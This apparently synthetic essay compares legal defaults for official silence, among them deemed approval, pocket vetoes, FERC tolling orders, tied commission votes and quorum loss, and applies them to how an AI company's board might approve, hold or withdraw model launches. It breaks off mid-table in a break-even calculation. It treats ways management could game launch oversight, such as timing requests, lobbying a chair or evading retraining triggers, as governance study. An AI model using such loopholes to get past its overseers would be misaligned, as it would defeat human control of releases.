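### Why California warns the neighbours

Under California's Permit Streamlining Act of 1977, a building project can be deemed approved if the local authority doesn't decide on its permit in time. Ellinwood explains in *The "deemed approved" remedy for untimely processing must give heads up* that slow permits make housing more expensive, and that developers persuaded the legislature to give the deadlines some force.

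The rule allowed a project to be approved without public notice, which became a problem when the city of Ojai missed its deadline on a project and the developer sued to have it approved. The city argued that approval without notice would violate the rights of the neighbours, who had never had a chance to object. In 1986, a court rejected that defence because the city was to blame for the missing notice, but it did not decide whether the neighbours' rights had been violated. The legislature changed the law the next year. A permit is now deemed approved only if the public has had notice of the project. If the authority fails to give notice, the applicant may do so, but the applicant's notice must warn that the project will count as approved if the authority does not act within 60 days.

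The warning is there because deemed approval removes the meeting where neighbours would normally speak. Unlike the developer and the authority, they may not know about the deadline. Once warned, they can press the authority to decide, which makes an accidental approval less likely.

California's courts have enforced the notice requirement. In 1999, a man named Mahon applied to build two houses in San Mateo County. The county sent the neighbours a description of the houses and a date for comments, and many of them objected. The application then went back and forth between county bodies for years. Mahon sued, arguing that the houses were approved because the county had missed its deadline. He lost in 2006 because the county's notice had not told the neighbours that silence could count as approval.

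Local officials could also avoid the deadline. The time limits started only after the authority made a decision required by state environmental law, and many authorities made that decision at the same meeting where they approved the project. Ellinwood, whose firm advised developers, complained that authorities could delay the environmental decision indefinitely.

An AI company could give a similar warning of a pending launch to the staff who ran the safety tests, the outside testers and anyone else entitled to raise concerns. The notice would include the date on which the board's silence will count as approval. The general public is harder to reach, since a company will rarely announce an unreleased model to everyone it might harm.

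### Silence with a letter of objections

Officials sometimes let a deadline pass on purpose. In the United States, a Native American tribe that wants to run a casino usually needs an agreement with the state, called a compact. Under the Indian Gaming Regulatory Act of 1988, the Secretary of the Interior has 45 days to approve or disapprove the compact. If the secretary does neither, it counts as approved, but only to the extent it is lawful.

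Congress meant the deadline to force a decision. *Agency Pragmatism in Addressing Law's Failure* (Washburn, 2018) describes how secretaries have instead let compacts take effect more than seventy-five times by neither approving nor rejecting them, while sending letters that set out their legal objections to parts of them. The practice developed after 1996, when the Supreme Court struck down part of the act and damaged the system for negotiating compacts. The secretary could then have to choose between approving terms of doubtful legality and blocking a casino that a tribe needed.

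Silence gave the secretary a third option, letting the tribe open its casino without endorsing terms that might be illegal. The limit in the statute helped, because unlawful terms stayed unlawful after the 45 days ran out. A company could put a similar limit on its own deemed-approval rule, so that silence never authorises a launch that breaks the law or the company's safety rules.

Sending the letters is more honest than saying nothing, since everyone can see what the secretary thought was wrong. But the letters leave it unclear what the secretary has decided. Washburn asks whether a court can review the silence and how much weight it should give to the letter. One of the seven directors could create the same confusion by sending management a memo about a model's dangers and then letting the ten days pass. The launch would go ahead, and anyone it harmed would have written proof that a director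 had seen the danger and not voted against the launch.

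## Deemed rejection and approvals that expire

Unlike a hold, deemed rejection ends an unanswered launch request on a known date. If the seven directors have not decided by day 10, management can start on a new request the next morning instead of sending reminders about the old one.

A known end date also helps anyone who wants to appeal. Courts and other appeal bodies usually want a final decision before they hear a challenge, and a rule that turns silence into refusal provides one. A company has to create its own route of appeal for launches. Its rules could, for example, let management take a request to the full board if a launch committee lets it lapse. If the full board also lets it lapse, there is often nobody higher to appeal to, and management can only apply again.

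### Ten days to sign a bill

The US Constitution provides for both deemed approval and deemed rejection in a single sentence. Once Congress presents a bill, the President has ten days, not counting Sundays, to sign it or return it with objections. If the President does neither, the bill becomes law "unless the Congress by their Adjournment prevent its Return" (University of Chicago Press, *Article 1, Section 7, Clauses 2 and 3*). In that case the bill dies, which Americans call a pocket veto.

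The Heritage Foundation's *The Pocket Veto Clause* explains that the default changes because, when Congress adjourns early, the President's right to ten days of review conflicts with Congress's right to override a veto. If Congress adjourned on day 4 and the unsigned bill still became law on day 10, the President would have had only four days to return it. If the bill died instead, Congress would lose its chance to override. The Constitution settles the conflict in the President's favour. The Supreme Court confirmed in *The Pocket Veto Case* (1929) that a bill dies if a session of Congress ends within the ten days and the President has neither signed nor returned it.

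A pocket veto is stronger than a regular one. According to Stuessy (2019), in *Regular Vetoes and Pocket Vetoes*, a President who returns a bill must give objections, and Congress can override the veto with two thirds of the votes in each house. After a pocket veto, Congress has nothing to override, so it has to introduce the bill again, pass it through both houses and present it a second time. By July 2019, Presidents had vetoed 2,576 bills, 1,066 of them by pocket veto. The total overstates the importance of the practice, because most vetoes before 1961 concerned private bills, which benefited particular people.

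A company could create the same imbalance by accident. If management can appeal a recorded refusal but not a lapsed request, directors who want to stop a launch are better off letting the request lapse. Any right of appeal should therefore also cover lapsed requests.

Deemed approval under the ten-day rule has become rare. Roll Call's *As Congress leans on ‘pro formas,’ bills become law without Trump signature* (2026) counts nine measures that became law this way in about half a century, whereas Grover Cleveland let 283 through in his first term. Two of the nine came in July 2026. One was a large housing bill that President Trump declined to sign because the Senate had not passed an elections bill he wanted. CBS News' *Bipartisan housing bill automatically becomes law after Trump refuses to sign it* reported that it became law at midnight on 11 July. Trump had cancelled the signing ceremony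 a few hours beforehand, and leaving the bill unsigned let him protest without stopping it.

Congress has some control over which default applies to its bills. Since 2007, partly to avoid pocket vetoes, it has often held very short sessions at which it usually does no business. The Justice Department's *Pocket Veto Clause* adds that Congress can time its bills so that the tenth day does not fall during a long break.

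Presidents and Congress have also disagreed about which default applied. President George H. W. Bush tried to pocket veto two bills during breaks within a session, and Congress treated both as law because Bush had not returned them.

Suppose a company copied the Constitution and decided that the board's silence counts as approval of a launch if the board is able to meet, and as rejection if it is not. Management could send the file so that day 10 fell in a week when the directors were technically available but very busy. Someone would also have to rule before the launch on whether the board had been able to meet, because outsiders might already have copied the model by the time of a later ruling.

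### Thirty days to reconsider a pipeline

The Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC) decides whether companies may build gas pipelines between US states. Anyone who wants to challenge an approval in court must first ask FERC to reconsider it, a step called rehearing. Under the Natural Gas Act, if FERC does not act on the request within 30 days, the request may count as denied, and the objector then has 60 days to go to court.

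The pipeline's opponents make the request, so if FERC does not act, the approval stays in force. A deemed denial still helps them, because they cannot sue while the request is pending.

For decades, FERC kept them waiting with tolling orders. Within the 30 days, its secretary would grant rehearing "for the limited purpose of further consideration", which gave the commission more time without setting a new deadline. The Congressional Research Service's *For Whom the FERC Tolls* (2020) describes the effect on two Pennsylvania homeowners. FERC approved the Atlantic Sunrise pipeline on 3 February 2017, and less than two weeks later the pipeline company went to court to take rights over their land. The homeowners asked for rehearing and got a tolling order. The company obtained the land rights in August and began construction in September. FERC denied the rehearing request in December, and only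 then could the homeowners challenge the approval in court.

In June 2020, the full D.C. Circuit rejected the practice in *Allegheny Defense Project v. FERC*, although courts had accepted it since 1969. The act let FERC respond to a request by granting rehearing, denying it, or cancelling or changing its order, but not by giving itself more time. The court held that a real grant of rehearing needs "at least some substantive engagement with the application". It also noted that FERC had never authorised its secretary to act on such requests. The homeowners won the right to an earlier hearing but lost their case, because the court upheld FERC's finding that there was a market need for the pipeline.

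A company that adopts deemed rejection could undo it in the same way. If the chair may write "still under consideration" on day 9 of every request, no request ever lapses, and the board can keep a launch on hold indefinitely. An extension is easier to defend if it has an end date and the director who asks for it has to name the question that is still open.

FERC stopped issuing tolling orders in these cases the day after the ruling. If it misses the 30-day deadline, its secretary now generally issues one of two notices, according to FERC's *Recent Changes in Commission Rehearing Practice* (2020). Both acknowledge that the request may count as denied, and in one of them FERC also promises a later order on the objector's arguments. In a later case, the pipeline company argued that this promise meant the matter was not yet final. The D.C. Circuit rejected that argument in May 2023, according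 to *D.C. Circuit Addresses Appeals of Rehearings Denied by Operation of Law* (Boughton and Rigney, 2023), so objectors can sue without waiting for the promised order.

Reasons given after a silent refusal may be of limited use to the person refused. In October 2025, FERC repealed a rule that had barred construction of gas projects while certain rehearing requests were pending. Environmental groups and others asked it to reconsider on 6 November, and it did not act within 30 days, which counted as a refusal. FERC's answer, published in the Federal Register (2026) on 24 February, upheld the repeal.

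The reasons came out about 80 days after the request could first count as denied. Objectors have 60 days from the earlier date to sue, so anyone who waited for the reasons would probably have been too late.

The groups also complained that companies could now build while objections were pending, and that neither FERC nor the courts had ever granted an affected person's motion to stop construction during that time. FERC replied that it could still order a stop in individual cases, and that Congress had not meant a rehearing request to halt a project automatically. An AI company that let safety staff ask the board to reconsider a launch would also have to decide whether to pause the launch while the request was pending. If the model stays public, 30 days without a board response hurts the objectors much more than it hurts management.

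### Blocking a launch without voting no

The main objection to deemed rejection is that directors can block a launch without explaining themselves or taking responsibility. In the company with seven directors, approval takes four votes, so four directors can stop a model by never replying, without voting against it. Management cannot tell whether to fix the safeguards or reschedule the meeting. If the delay hurts the company, each of the four can say they just needed more time.

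Directors can avoid responsibility under either a hold or deemed approval, so the objection is a better argument for discouraging them from staying silent than for allowing the launch.

One remedy is to require each director to record their own reasons, because a board that took no decision has no common reason to record. One director may have been ill while another thought the tests too thin. By day 10, each would have to enter a yes, a no or a description of what is missing, and management would receive the full list, including the blanks. Some entries, such as "needs more thought", will be useless, but management can act on a request for a missing cyberattack test. The duty does little about a director who ignores both the file and the form, unless the company attaches a consequence, such as losing a seat on the launch committee.

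A forced meeting deals better with neglect. If a request lapses, the chair must call a meeting within five days with the launch as its first item, and the minutes must show who attended and how each director voted. Directors who were avoiding the subject then have to vote, abstain in front of their colleagues or have their absence recorded. The meeting doesn't help if too few directors attend for a quorum.

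The company can also resubmit a lapsed request automatically. This saves management from starting again when the board failed to act only because of a holiday, provided that management updates any test results that have changed. But if a request could renew forever, the directors could keep the launch on hold by ignoring the request, as FERC once ignored objectors. Allowing only one resubmission prevents this.

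The remedies work better together. Suppose the request lapses on day 10 and goes back to the board on day 11, with each director's entry attached and a second deadline of day 21. If the board is silent again, the chair must hold the meeting by day 26. The board might still not approve the launch, but by then management would know who had opposed it, who had not turned up and what evidence might change the result.

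### When an approval runs out

A board's inaction can also end an approval it has already given. If the approval has an expiry date, permission lapses unless the directors renew it. Merger clearance in the United States works this way, since companies that do not close the deal within a year of clearance must file again.

A date is the simplest trigger for expiry because anyone can check it, but it doesn't account for changes to the model. A 90-day approval stays valid even if engineers rebuild half the model on day 5, then expires on day 90 even if nothing has changed.

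The company could instead end the approval when the model is trained further. This follows the risk more closely, but the directors may not know about the training. The engineers and managers who do know are the people who want to launch. They may also disagree in good faith about whether a small adjustment counts as further training.

New test results are the most direct reason for a board to reconsider an approval, but also the most awkward trigger for ending it. If any new result ended an approval, management would have a strong reason to stop testing. A company can reduce this problem by scheduling tests in advance and ending the approval if a test is late or its result is clearly worse than the one in the board's file.

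Expiry is harsher for a model that people already use. If an approval ends on day 90 and the board lacks a quorum that week, hospitals and businesses could lose a service they depend on, even though nobody has found anything wrong with it.

American law protects holders of federal licences from this kind of accident. Under section 558 of the *Administrative Procedure Act* (National Archives), if the holder makes a timely and sufficient application to renew a licence for a continuing activity, the licence does not expire until the agency makes its final decision. Nuclear power plants have a separate rule, but for most nuclear licences "timely" means at least 30 days before the end date, according to *Effect of timely renewal application* in the eCFR, the government's online collection of regulations.

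The licence therefore stays in force until the agency acts. This is fair to licence holders, who cannot make the agency work faster, but the end date then binds only those who fail to apply in time. If an AI company copied the rule unchanged, its approvals would continue past their end dates whenever the board was slow to act.

The same section of the act normally requires an agency to give a licence holder a written warning and a chance to comply before it withdraws a licence. The agency can skip this step if public health or safety requires. But someone at the agency still has to act, and a board that has not answered a renewal request may not respond to a safety warning either. A company could let a public model stay available for a limited period, perhaps 30 days, while a timely renewal request is pending, and end that protection at once if a scheduled test finds a serious new danger.

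### Approved on day 0, retrained on day 20, launched on day 40

Suppose the seven directors vote on day 0 to approve an unreleased model. On day 20, engineers train it further to improve its programming. Management wants to launch it on day 40, and nobody has consulted the board again. Whether management may launch the model depends on what the directors wrote into their approval.

| What ends the approval | Position on day 40 |
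|---|---|
| Nothing | The approval stands, if its wording covers the retrained model |
| 30 days | It ended on day 30, and would have done so without the retraining |
| 60 days | It stands, although the directors saw tests of the older version |
| Further training | It ended on day 20 |
| New test results | It stands if nobody has tested the model since day 0 |

Only the rule about further training ends the approval for the right reason, which is that the model has changed. The 30-day limit also ends it, but only because of the launch date, and the company could have launched the retrained model on day 29. The rule about test results gives the worst outcome, because the company may launch the model as a result of not checking what the retraining had done.

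If the approval ended on day 20, management needs a new one. Suppose the tests take eight days and the board receives a new file on day 28. The new deadline is then day 38. If silence counts as approval and the directors don't respond, the retrained model launches on day 40, although perhaps no director has read its test results. How strict an expiry rule is therefore depends on whether silence counts as approval of the next request.

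The federal renewal rule would be a mistake here. If the approval had a 30-day limit and management's renewal application on day 28 kept it in force, the company could launch on day 40 based on a vote on an earlier version of the model. The rule is meant to protect activities already under way, and this model has no users yet.

The directors could make the trigger hard to evade by approving a particular set of weights and recording its digital fingerprint, a short code that changes if any number in the file changes. The release system would block any model whose fingerprint did not match. This would detect further training even if nobody reported it, but not changes outside the weights, such as weaker filters or access to new tools. The approval would need to list those separately.

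A strict trigger also creates a perverse incentive if the retraining on day 20 was a safety fix. The approval still covers the old version, so management could launch it on day 40 without the fix to avoid another vote. The directors can prevent this by ending the old version's approval as soon as the company finds a serious fault in it, and by promising a shorter deadline for a request that contains only the fix. The company should still rerun all the tests, since training that corrects one behaviour can make another worse.

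## Tied votes, missing quorums and decisions by a chair

A board can also miss its deadline because, after reviewing and debating a launch, its vote is tied. If inaction counts as approval, the launch then goes ahead even though half the directors voted against it. American regulators have let several requests through this way, and courts have struggled to determine who, if anyone, made the decision.

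### A request granted by a tie

American telephone companies can ask their regulator, the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), to stop applying particular rules to them. By law, a request is "deemed granted" if the FCC does not deny it by a deadline. Verizon made such a request for its broadband services. One of the FCC's five seats was vacant, and the four members split two to two on a draft order that would have granted only part of the request. The deadline passed in 2006, and the FCC announced in a press release that Verizon's request had been granted by operation of law.

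Sprint Nextel and other competitors sued, arguing that a tie normally leaves things as they are and that the vote had therefore refused the request. They lost in the D.C. Circuit in *Sprint Nextel Corporation v. Federal Communications Commission* (2007). The judges reasoned that although the four members had voted, the FCC as a body had not acted. Congress had specified in advance what would happen if the FCC did not act, so Congress had granted the request and there was no FCC decision to review. The FCC had also given no reasons for the court to review. The competitors pointed to a joint statement by the two members who had supported the draft, but those two had not wanted to grant the whole request.

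Verizon therefore got more than the draft's supporters were willing to give it. The same could happen in a launch committee of four if two members would release a model only to vetted security firms and the other two oppose any release. The motion for a restricted release fails on a tie, the deadline passes, and under deemed approval the model goes to everyone, which none of the four wanted. A company that insists on deemed approval could at least limit it to a restricted release on terms the board set in advance.

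The competitors also warned that the FCC could now avoid the courts by letting deadlines pass on purpose. The judges saw no sign of bad faith, but they conceded that they could not review "what may be the hardest cases" when the commissioners tied. Two members of Congress, John Dingell and Ed Markey, called for written opinions and an end to grants by inaction, according to the Benton Institute's *U.S. court lets stand Verizon deregulation*.

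### A $3 billion bill that nobody approved

The energy regulator FERC faced the same problem with more money at stake. In February 2014, ISO New England, the nonprofit that runs New England's electricity markets, held an auction in which power companies sell commitments to have capacity available three years later. Too few of them competed, so fallback pricing rules applied, and the region's yearly capacity cost rose from about $1.2 billion to about $3 billion.

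FERC had 60 days to review the result, after which the prices would take effect unless it intervened. It asked for more information, received it, and was still tied two to two when the new deadline passed. Two members thought the evidence suggested somebody had abused market power and wanted FERC to examine whether the prices were reasonable. The other two would have approved the prices, and one of them believed FERC had no authority to examine prices if the auction had followed its approved rules.

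The consumer group Public Citizen and the state of Connecticut went to court. In *Public Citizen, Inc. v. Federal Energy Regulatory Commission* (2016), the D.C. Circuit again found no decision to review. The judges called the theory that FERC lacked authority "questionable at best" but had no power to rule on it. The objectors could still file a complaint about prices already in force. They pointed out that they would then have to prove the prices were unreasonable, so the tie had made their challenge harder as well as delaying it.

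A tied vote can still produce an outcome that someone has to defend. The Federal Election Commission has six members, at most three from any one party, so it often deadlocks. If there is no majority to investigate a complaint, the commission has to dismiss it. The law expressly allows the person who complained to sue over a failure to act, and courts treat the statements of the members who voted to dismiss as the commission's reasons.

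### Making each member explain

Congress added a similar rule for FERC on 23 October 2018, as the U.S. Code records. The version first proposed in the Senate, printed in the Congressional Record's *Fair RATES Act* (2018), would have let objectors challenge any failure to act. The final text applies only when FERC fails to act because of a two-to-two split or a missing quorum, and not for other reasons such as neglect. After a split or missing quorum, FERC's inaction counts as an order accepting the change. Objectors can challenge that order, and each member must explain their views in writing on the record.

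The first court to apply it had to decide whose reasons to review. PJM Interconnection, which manages the grid for about fifty million people, had rewritten its auction rules in 2021, and the change took effect after FERC's four members tied. Power generators argued that a divided commission has no common reasons, so a court must always find the outcome arbitrary. In *PJM Power Providers Group v. Federal Energy Regulatory Commission* (2023), the Third Circuit rejected this argument because it would let anyone overturn a tied result just by suing. The judges examined the reasoning of the two members who had supported the change, found it sound and upheld the new rules.

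Legal Planet's *Reviewing Agency Indecision* (2023) identifies the problem in the case, which is how to assess the reasons for inaction when the people who failed to act disagree completely. The court treats the opinion of two members out of four as the agency's own, which is workable, if slightly artificial. The judges noted, though, that two members can also outvote a third when only three attend.

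A company could ask the same of its directors, but it should set a deadline for their explanations, which the 2018 law does not do. A guide in the EBA Brief (2023), a journal for energy lawyers, reports that one FERC member filed a statement on PJM's rules one day before the deadline for objectors to request a rehearing. In another tied case that autumn, objectors counted their 30 days from the notice announcing that the change had taken effect. FERC counted from the previous day, a public holiday, when its own deadline to act had expired, and rejected their requests as late. People who want to challenge a decision that took effect through inaction need to know exactly when it did so, because no signed document records the date.

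A board with an odd number of seats can still tie when some are vacant. FERC has five seats, but the Congressional Research Service's *The Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC)* (2025) found that all five were filled only 46% of the time between January 2009 and April 2025. For 29% of that period, the commission was evenly divided between the two parties. Members of different parties often agree, however, and the EBA Brief counted only three uses of the 2018 rule, one of them caused by two recusals rather than a tie.

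### When a tie blocks a safeguard

Treating a tie as a no, as the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission does, is the obvious remedy, but it does not always produce a cautious result. *NRC Stalemates on Security Improvements*, from POGO, a watchdog group that wanted stricter rules, describes two-to-two votes that rejected recommendations from the commission's own staff and left weaker rules in place. One recommendation would have given the public more information about security inspections at nuclear plants. Another would have required plants to prepare for more attackers with deadlier weapons.

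When an AI company's board ties over a model that is already public, whoever drafts the motion can decide the result. Suppose one of the seven seats is vacant and the six directors split three to three over new evidence of danger. A motion to withdraw the model would fail, and the model would stay up. A motion to keep the model available would also fail, and the model should presumably come down. The company can avoid this by adopting a tie rule that specifies what happens to the model, whatever the motion. For example, a tie over a serious new danger could take the model offline.

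### What FERC's staff could do without FERC

A missing quorum is easier to plan for than a tie because a body can often foresee it. On 3 February 2017, FERC had three members, the minimum for a quorum, and one was leaving that day. Before losing its quorum, FERC issued its *Order Delegating Further Authority to Staff in Absence of Quorum* (2017). The members feared that new prices would otherwise take effect because FERC had not acted, with no refunds for customers and no right of appeal, as had happened after the New England auction.

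The order let staff allow a price change to take effect, subject to refund and to a later decision by the commission. Refunds were not available for price cuts or first-time electricity prices, so for those the staff could open a proceeding to protect customers. They could also extend deadlines where the law permitted it, and act on uncontested waiver requests and settlements. They could not decide requests for rehearing. The new powers would end no later than 14 days after the commission regained its quorum.

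According to the Congressional Research Service's *The Loss of Quorum at the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission* (2017), FERC could not make new rules or give final approval to gas pipelines and certain mergers without a quorum, but staff could keep analysing applications and drafting orders for the members to vote on later.

The quorum returned on 10 August, when a new member was sworn in, and FERC (2017) announced that voting on the delayed orders would soon begin. FERC's *Staff Activities During the No-Quorum Period* (2017) reports that the staff had by then issued 200 orders under the new powers, 68 of which were subject to a further order from the commission. The powers expired on 23 August. The six-month gap still slowed approvals. The Washington Examiner's *FERC faces ‘backlog’ as it ramps back up* expected a queue of pipeline approvals and noted that the mileage of newly approved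 power lines had in some cases halved.

The staff's powers were also easier to defend because they were limited. JD Supra's *The Validity of Substantive Delegation Orders by FERC Staff* found little legal risk in letting staff grant extra time or open investigations, because these are not final decisions. Most of the provisional price orders could also be corrected later with money.

A board of seven directors that expects to lose its quorum could copy much of what FERC did. It could let a named officer continue outside testers' access, tighten the monitoring of a public model or extend a deadline. The launch itself is different because its harm may not be reversible. A customer who overpays for electricity for six months can get a refund, but no refund can undo an attack carried out with a model that the staff released provisionally. FERC's members also knew the date they would lose their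 quorum. A board that loses three directors in one weekend would have no time to draft an order, so it needs a standing delegation already in place.

Delegation has drawbacks even when it works. Bednar and Phillips (2026) point out in *Commission Quorums* that staff may make policy without anyone accountable above them. Some agencies also record their delegations in staff manuals or internal files, so outsiders, and sometimes the staff, can't tell which powers remain. FERC's order was public and fairly precise, which is probably one reason it caused so little confusion.

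### Two members left from a group of three

The National Labor Relations Board, which rules on disputes between employers and unions, let two members exercise all its powers and lost in the Supreme Court. The board has five seats and needs three members for a quorum. In December 2007 it had four members, two of whom were about to leave. It delegated all its powers to a group of three, knowing that one of them would leave within days. By law, two members are a quorum of such a group, so the remaining two continued alone and decided almost 600 cases over the next 27 months.

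New Process Steel, a company that had lost before the two members, challenged their authority. In *New Process Steel v. NLRB* (2010), the Supreme Court ruled for the company by five votes to four. The majority held that a group of three must keep three members to keep its authority. Two of them can act while the third is ill or recused, but not when there is no third member. Otherwise, the majority reasoned, the board could have avoided its own quorum requirement with a single vote to delegate its powers. The dissenters thought that the statute's wording allowed the arrangement and that stopping the board's work altogether helped nobody.

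The ruling did not strike down every delegation. Bednar and Phillips read it as suggesting that powers given to staff before a board loses its quorum remain valid. FERC's order cites four later appeal rulings that upheld the authority of the labour board's staff while the board lacked a quorum.

A launch committee of three directors raises the same question if one of them resigns. Delaware's rules on committees differ from the labour board's statute, so the result may be different, but the company should not leave it to a court. Its resolution can specify whether two members may continue, for how long, and whether the committee keeps its powers if the full board falls below a quorum. A mistake would be hard to repair, because a company cannot redo a launch the way the labour board could decide its cases again.

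Other bodies avoid the problem by letting the quorum shrink. Until 2005 the Federal Trade Commission needed three of its five members, but its chair's frequent recusals caused quorum problems, so it changed the rule to a majority of the members who are in office and not recused. In 2025, after President Trump removed all but one of the National Credit Union Administration's board members, the agency announced that a single member is a quorum when there are no others. George Farley tried roughly the same thing at Applied Energetics, without success.

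These rules keep a body working, but they can leave one person in control of it. Bednar and Phillips studied 76 federal commissions and found that Congress tends to choose quorum rules that protect discussion, while the commissions prefer rules that let them keep operating during vacancies. A board of directors that sets its own quorum would probably have the same preference as the commissions.

Strict quorum rules can also cause long delays. The Merit Systems Protection Board, which hears appeals from dismissed federal employees, had no quorum for five years from 2017 and built up a backlog of 3,800 cases. It lost its quorum again in 2025, and was one of fifteen commissions that lacked a quorum at some point between January and early October of that year. The Consumer Product Safety Commission has a more moderate rule. If vacancies leave only two members, those two can act as a quorum for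 six months. A company's board could adopt a similar rule with a shorter period, after which the remaining directors would lose the power to approve launches unless they had filled the empty seats.

### Seventy-two hours at the United Nations

A body with all its members in place may still be unable to meet. When the pandemic stopped the UN General Assembly from meeting in March 2020, it adopted a temporary procedure for making decisions. The Assembly's president circulated a draft decision and set a deadline of at least 72 hours. The decision counted as adopted unless any of the 193 members objected by the deadline, and the Assembly would take note of it once it could meet again.

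This procedure also treated silence as consent, but it was much safer than the one that granted Verizon's petition, because a single government could block a UN text by objecting. Verizon's petition was granted in full even though half the FCC's members opposed the draft order. The Assembly adopted a resolution on global solidarity against the virus this way in early April 2020. A rival Russian draft, which also criticised sanctions, failed because several members objected.

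The procedure suits texts that diplomats have already negotiated. It does little to settle a disputed question, because any member can block a decision that nearly everyone else wants. It also depends on each government having someone to read the drafts. UN members have permanent missions to do this, but a company director on holiday may not see a draft in time.

Under a UN-style rule, a launch would go ahead after three days unless one of the seven directors objected. In Delaware, the directors would have to set this up in advance, as a condition on the chief executive's authority. The rule protects against ties and missing quorums better than a veto that needs a majority. One reachable director is enough to stop a launch, but there is no protection if none can be reached.

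### A reviewer who may approve but not refuse

Instead of relying on whichever director is available, a company can authorize one person, usually the chair, to act for the rest. It is difficult to decide what the chair may do alone, but rules for medical and psychological research contain one answer.

In the United States, most federally funded studies on people need approval from an ethics committee, called an institutional review board. The committee normally decides at a meeting attended by a majority of its members, including at least one whose main concerns are not scientific. Some studies qualify for expedited review, in which the chair, or an experienced member chosen by the chair, reviews the study alone. That reviewer can approve the study or require changes, but only the full committee can reject it.

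Letting a lone reviewer approve a study but not refuse it makes sense given which studies qualify. They must fall into categories published by the government, such as surveys or small blood samples, and involve no more than minimal risk, meaning roughly the risks of daily life or a routine medical examination. Minor changes to already approved studies also qualify. Wrongly approving a survey does little harm, but if one reviewer could refuse it, a researcher might lose a year's work because that person disliked the topic. The committee must also tell all its members what the reviewer has approved, so a colleague can raise a concern afterwards.

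For the launch of a powerful new model, however, a wrong approval is the worse mistake. It may harm people who had no say in it, while a wrong refusal delays a product, usually by days or weeks. This suggests the opposite design, in which a chair acting alone may pause a launch but not approve it. Both designs let one person take the step that would do less harm if it were wrong, and leave the other step to the group.

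The ethics rule could still suit small requests, such as a fix for a bug in a public model's filters. But management might describe a major upgrade as a small fix. Under the research rules, the government sets the categories, and the reviewer, not the researcher, judges whether a study carries more than minimal risk. A board could likewise write a list of minor changes and let the chair send anything doubtful to the full board.

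### A chair who may hold but not release

How much a power to hold adds depends on what silence already does. In the table, holding includes taking a public model offline.

| Situation, with the rest of the board silent | If the chair may only hold | If the chair may only release |
|---|---|---|
| The launch needs the board's approval | The model stays in, as it would anyway | The chair can launch it |
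| The launch goes ahead unless the board objects | The chair can stop it | The model goes out, as it would anyway |
| The model is public and a new danger appears | The chair can take it offline | The model stays up |

Where the board has an approval right and the chair can only hold a launch, it stays blocked until the directors return. That can take months or years, as it did at FERC and the appeals board for federal employees. This is the best argument for letting the chair release models as well. A chair who approves a launch also has to read the file, sign the decision and give reasons, and no one did all of that for Verizon's petition or the New England prices. Delay isn't always the careful choice either, for example if the new model fixes a serious fault in the one customers are using.

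However, management has good reason to lobby a chair who can release a model. Under the seven-director company's ordinary rule, management has to persuade four directors. If the chair can act alone when the others are away, management has to persuade only the chair, and it can time its request for a week when they are away. This doesn't require a bribe. A chair who talks to the chief executive every day, admires the engineers and hears that a rival will launch on Tuesday may honestly come to agree with management. If the chair can only put a launch on hold, persuading the chair gains management much less, because the launch still needs four votes.

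A chair might also misuse a power to hold, blocking a good model out of excessive caution or to win an unrelated argument with the chief executive. The company can require the chair to give written reasons within a day and let the board lift the hold by an ordinary vote. It is harder to decide what happens if the board cannot meet. If the hold expires after ten days regardless, a launch that needs no approval goes ahead before the board has considered the chair's objection. If the hold never expires, one person can block the company's main product indefinitely. FERC tied the end of its staff's powers to the return of its quorum, and a chair's hold could similarly last until the board has been able to meet for, say, 14 days. To prevent a very long hold, the company could require a second independent director to confirm it every month.

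Conflicts of interest affect the two powers differently. A chair who owns shares in the company gains from a release, which makes that chair's decision to hold more believable, while a chair who owns shares in a competitor would gain from a hold. The company has to check for both conflicts and give the decision to someone else if it finds either. It also matters which board the chair sits on. Kolter, who chairs OpenAI's safety committee, is not a director of the company that launches the models, which removes one source of pressure but not the others.

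The chair may also be the person who cannot be reached. For the US trade commission, the U.S. Code sets the order of succession in advance, so no vote is needed. The vice chair takes over if the chair is absent or unable to act, and if the commission has neither, the member with the longest continuous service does. An AI company's list of successors should contain only directors who are not executives, since the next most senior person is otherwise quite likely to be the one who asked for the launch.

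The company also has to define absence, for example as no reply to two phone calls and a message within four hours. Otherwise, management could declare a sceptical chair unreachable and ask a friendlier deputy to decide. This works only if the deputy can release the model. If the people on the list can only hold a launch, management gains nothing by choosing between them, and the company could safely give all of them that power at once. If two people could release the model, they might give contradictory answers, and the company would need another rule to decide which one counts.

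Naming three people will cover most weekends and holidays. If none of them replies, the chair's powers make no difference, and whether the launch goes ahead depends on the default the company chose for when the board does not act.

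## Which default is safer: the arguments and the arithmetic

Whether the default should be to release the model or hold it back depends partly on arithmetic. A launch that goes wrong can do far more harm than a few days' delay, but it is much less likely than a launch that goes well. People who disagree about the default often disagree about how to weigh the severity of a bad launch against its likelihood, or about whether anybody would use the extra days to study the model.

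### What each default takes for granted

The case for deemed approval starts from the fact that management has already tested the model. If management is competent, most of the launches it proposes are safe, so waiting for a silent board mostly delays good products. Directors also have a reason to reply before the deadline, because they lose their say once it passes. If a bad model is launched, the company can take it offline.

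All of these premises can be disputed. Management wants to launch, so its approval is weaker evidence than an outsider's. Gersen found that deadlines speed up American agencies only modestly, and a director who would rather not argue with the chief executive may even welcome a rule that lets the launch proceed if the board does nothing. Recall works only for a model on the company's own servers, and only against harm that takes time to build up.

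Supporters of a hold argue that a few days' delay does little harm compared with a disaster, especially as most of the people a bad model harms have no vote. They also assume that somebody will use the time. The delay gives the board more information if the directors come back and read the file or an outside tester sends in a late result, but it achieves nothing if the board approves the launch two weeks later without reading the file.

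The argument for deemed rejection rests on the same premises as the argument for a hold, plus the premise that test results become outdated. That last premise is plausible for a model that engineers are still changing, but less convincing for a finished one.

Standing delegation would be better than any of these if the delegate were nearly as good a judge as the board and much easier to reach. The delegate's judgment is the doubtful part. A delegate who tends to agree with management adds little to management's own review.

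### A break-even test

Suppose the seven directors have not answered by day 10. The company can launch the model now or hold it for *d* days while somebody reviews it. Let *p* be the chance that the model is unsafe, and *L* the loss from launching an unsafe model and never withdrawing it. If a recall would prevent a share *r* of that loss, the remaining loss is *L* × (1 − *r*).

Waiting prevents this loss only if the review catches the problem, which has a chance of *k*. The expected benefit of waiting is therefore *p* × *k* × *L* × (1 − *r*). If the model is safe, waiting gains nothing and costs *c* a day, so the expected cost is (1 − *p*) × *c* × *d*. Holding is better when

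*p* × *k* × *L* × (1 − *r*) > (1 − *p*) × *c* × *d*

The two sides are equal when *p* is *cd* / (*cd* + *kL*(1 − *r*)). The company should hold the model if *p* is above that value and launch if it is below. The table assumes, for illustration, a loss of $10 billion and a delay cost of $20 million a day.

| Situation | *k* | *r* | *d* | Break-even *p* |
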